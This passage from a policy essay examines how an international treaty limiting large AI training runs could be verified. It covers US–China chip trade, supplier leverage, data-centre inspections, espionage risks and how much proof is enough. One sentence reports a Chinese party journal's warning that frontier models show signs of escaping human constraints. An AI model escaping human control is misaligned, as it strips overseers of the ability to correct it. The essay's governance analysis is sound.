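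Chinese companies still want the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that in late October mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card that American rules allow. Some 600,000 H200s were still waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing refused to approve large imports.

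But a treaty needs the Chinese government's consent, so what Beijing would give up for the chips matters more than what ByteDance would pay. Beijing evidently still values foreign chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest. In July officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. They wanted the companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models).

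A treaty would weaken this bargain by restricting the largest training runs. If nobody could train above 10²⁷ FLOP, China would have less use for large numbers of training chips. The suppliers would then mostly be offering chips for inference, which Beijing would rather do on Huawei's chips. The offer could still put some pressure on China, but probably too little to secure access to all its data centres on its own.

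Suppliers could offer China something it wants more than chips, such as chipmaking machines. But this would be a poor trade for a verifier, because the machines could keep producing chips long after China left the agreement.

Negotiators may find it easier to agree on where the chips are kept than on how many China gets. Tom's Hardware reports that American rules required Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing's preference fits well with renting out chips in third countries, which would also suit inspectors, but Washington's recent block on remote access works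 against this arrangement.

### Whether refusal uses up its own power

Huang argued in May that American export policy had "already largely backfired" by giving Huawei the Chinese market. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but some evidence supports it. Nvidia had 66 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024, according to the analysts Bernstein. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Ascend chips. Once companies have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, an offer of Nvidia chips is worth less to them.

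Kessler defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. On this view, the United States keeps its influence by selling chips, because a customer who depends on them would be harmed by losing access.

The events of 2026 are a problem for that argument. Washington offered H200s, and Beijing blocked most of the purchases to protect its own industry. China would probably have pursued self-sufficiency even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. But the refusal came more than three years after the first American controls, which had given China reason to expect that it could be cut off again. These events therefore don't show what Beijing would have done if supply had always been reliable.

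Refusing to sell chips to China increases demand for Huawei's chips, while refusing to sell memory and chipmaking machines limits how many Huawei can make. A supplier that wanted to keep China dependent for as long as possible would therefore sell it chips and withhold the machines. The United States has at times come close to this policy, but the Chinese government can see its purpose.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that chips are still a chokepoint. Smugglers get around export controls. Developers such as DeepSeek have built competitive models by using their hardware more efficiently. Countries also compete over how widely people use AI, and smaller models on ordinary chips may be enough for that. The article recommends combining export controls with compute thresholds, limits on access to finished models, and checks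 on who uses the cloud.

Supporters of controls can point out that Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. American developers can also adopt more efficient methods and apply them to far more chips. DeepSeek had to return to Nvidia hardware when it couldn't train its R2 model on Huawei's. If smuggling had met Chinese demand, the price of an H200 server would not have tripled.

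The supporters make the stronger case about the leverage chips provide now, but Chatham House is more persuasive about the future because it objects to treating chips as a permanent chokepoint. If Chinese chips improve under either policy, the power to refuse supply will provide less leverage in 2030 than it does now. Governments that want inspections should therefore ask for them soon in exchange for chips, instead of asking for a share of the revenue.

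### Getting the United States to accept inspection

Refusing chips to China puts no pressure on the United States, which has about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China would want to inspect American data centres, but the bargain so far gives the United States no reason to allow it.

The nuclear treaty had a similar imbalance. It exempted the five recognised nuclear powers from safeguards, and industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their companies at a disadvantage. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980, and the IAEA has inspected only a few of the eligible sites. A similar offer on AI would do little to reassure China, because an American agency could train a forbidden model at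 one of the excluded sites.

The supplying countries could in principle press the United States to accept inspections too, but their leverage is limited. American companies import most of their AI chips from Taiwan, so Taiwan could apply Belfield's rule and refuse to supply the United States unless it accepted inspections. However, Taiwan depends on American weapons and support against China. South Korea relies on American troops, and if it withheld memory, American companies could still buy from Micron, which is American. The Dutch company ASML uses American parts in its machines, which gives the US government a say in where ASML can sell them.

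These countries could more realistically ask for equal treatment at their own plants. Taiwan and South Korea could insist that inspectors count every AI chip and memory stack, whoever buys it, and give the totals to both the American and Chinese governments. The Netherlands and Japan could provide delivery records for chipmaking machines on the same terms. China would then have a good estimate of how many new chips American companies were receiving, even before inspectors entered an American data centre.

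Supplier countries could also ask for a vote in the inspectorate and for notice before the terms of supply changed. Chatham House names the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan among the countries whose industrial planning suffers when Washington changes its policy. Their companies lose sales whenever governments refuse a customer, so these countries have a fair claim to help decide when to refuse one.

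China can also apply some pressure through rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It restricted exports of several in April 2025 and widened the controls that October. After Trump met Xi Jinping, it suspended the wider controls for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027, while the two countries negotiated over trade (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It also kept separate limits on other critical minerals suspended until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

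Trump's decision to allow H200 sales also followed his meeting with Xi, which suggests that China can win concessions on chips. Nobody has reported that Beijing tried to trade minerals for inspections. If it did, it would face the same difficulty as chip suppliers, because each threat to withhold minerals would give the United States another reason to open its own mines.

Washington's best reason to accept inspections may be to learn what China is doing. While China depended on Nvidia, American officials could learn a lot about China's chips from Nvidia's sales records. They can learn much less about chips made in China unless China admits inspectors, and China would ask for the same access in return. As chip supply becomes less concentrated, the United States will therefore lose some of its power to demand inspections but have more to gain from mutual ones.

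There are also signs that some people close to the Chinese leadership take the dangers seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. This is much weaker evidence than an offer to admit inspectors would be, but a government that feared the technology would want less in return for accepting limits on it.

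### Inspection as espionage

Both governments will worry about what else inspectors might see. Baker describes three fears chip users may have: that reporting their chips' locations would expose sensitive sites, that inspections would give spies and saboteurs access, and that monitoring features in the chips would create new weaknesses. Nearly all states agreed to tell the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants were, so the first fear need not prevent an agreement. But a data centre may run military programs alongside commercial ones, and its owner might have to reveal both to prove neither breaks the rules.

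Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles without learning how the warheads worked. They looked inside the front of a missile while a soft cover hid the details of the warheads in it. A chip inspector could similarly check serial numbers and signed replies without reading anything in memory.

Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access to the most sensitive sites and make up for it with more automated monitoring. If inspectors still couldn't tell whether the chips were breaking the rules, the owner would have to switch them off. States could keep using any chips that inspectors could supervise. Even states that want no new chips would therefore have a reason to cooperate, provided they believe the other members would enforce the shutdown rule.

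In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better technology will not remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might want to know how many chips each side has, how the chips are connected, and how busy they are. The same information would show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

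Even location checks could reveal sensitive information. One reply shows roughly where a chip is, but daily replies from every chip would show how often a country's data centres break down. An analyst could combine these replies with satellite images and electricity data to work out when a company was training a new model. A state also has to consider what a rival's future AI could extract from the records handed over today.

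Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears espionage gives inspectors less data, which leaves the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Daley also recognises that his example has a limit, because a state that expects a lasting, decisive advantage from being first would have little reason to give its rival any warning. That objection applies most strongly to the United States.

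### How much proof is enough

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientist had calculated that either number was right. The two countries failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal. Daley uses the dispute to show that governments decide how much doubt they will accept.

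Negotiators over chips would have the same kind of argument about how many checks to allow. If a state had secretly moved one registered chip in a thousand, 300 random checks would have a 26 per cent chance of revealing it, and 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. Negotiators would still have to judge whether a 26 per cent chance is enough to deter a cheat, and whether the extra 2,700 checks are worth the secrets they might expose.

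Some people will use this uncertainty to defeat an agreement they dislike for other reasons. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but hard to do, and they emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest. Opponents of an AI agreement could make similar arguments about submarine data centres or stolen chip keys.

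Daley's first remedy is to design monitoring that separates proof of compliance from all other information, a property he calls filterability. Before an agreement begins, experts would test what each method reveals when inspectors use it repeatedly or combine it with other data. The inspected state could then check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such information in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a determined government.

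He also wants teams to test proposed ways of cheating under assumptions both sides have agreed on beforehand. A panel that both sides trust would publish its conclusions and margins of error but keep the methods secret, so that nobody could learn from the report how to cheat. An opponent could still claim that a secret cluster would escape notice, but would have to explain why the teams had found otherwise.

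The parties would also need to agree in advance on the punishment for cheating. Daley suggests starting with closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. Chip suppliers could then refuse to supply chips as a penalty for breaking a promise, which China might accept more easily than a demand it had to meet before receiving anything. The penalty would have to come during a forbidden training run, because afterwards the owner could already have copied the model.

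Testing verification methods before governments agree on a treaty has a precedent. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is changing too quickly to wait that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests involving chipmakers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and government agencies. The first tests could be national or unofficial, and could begin before Washington and Beijing settle the terms of chip sales.
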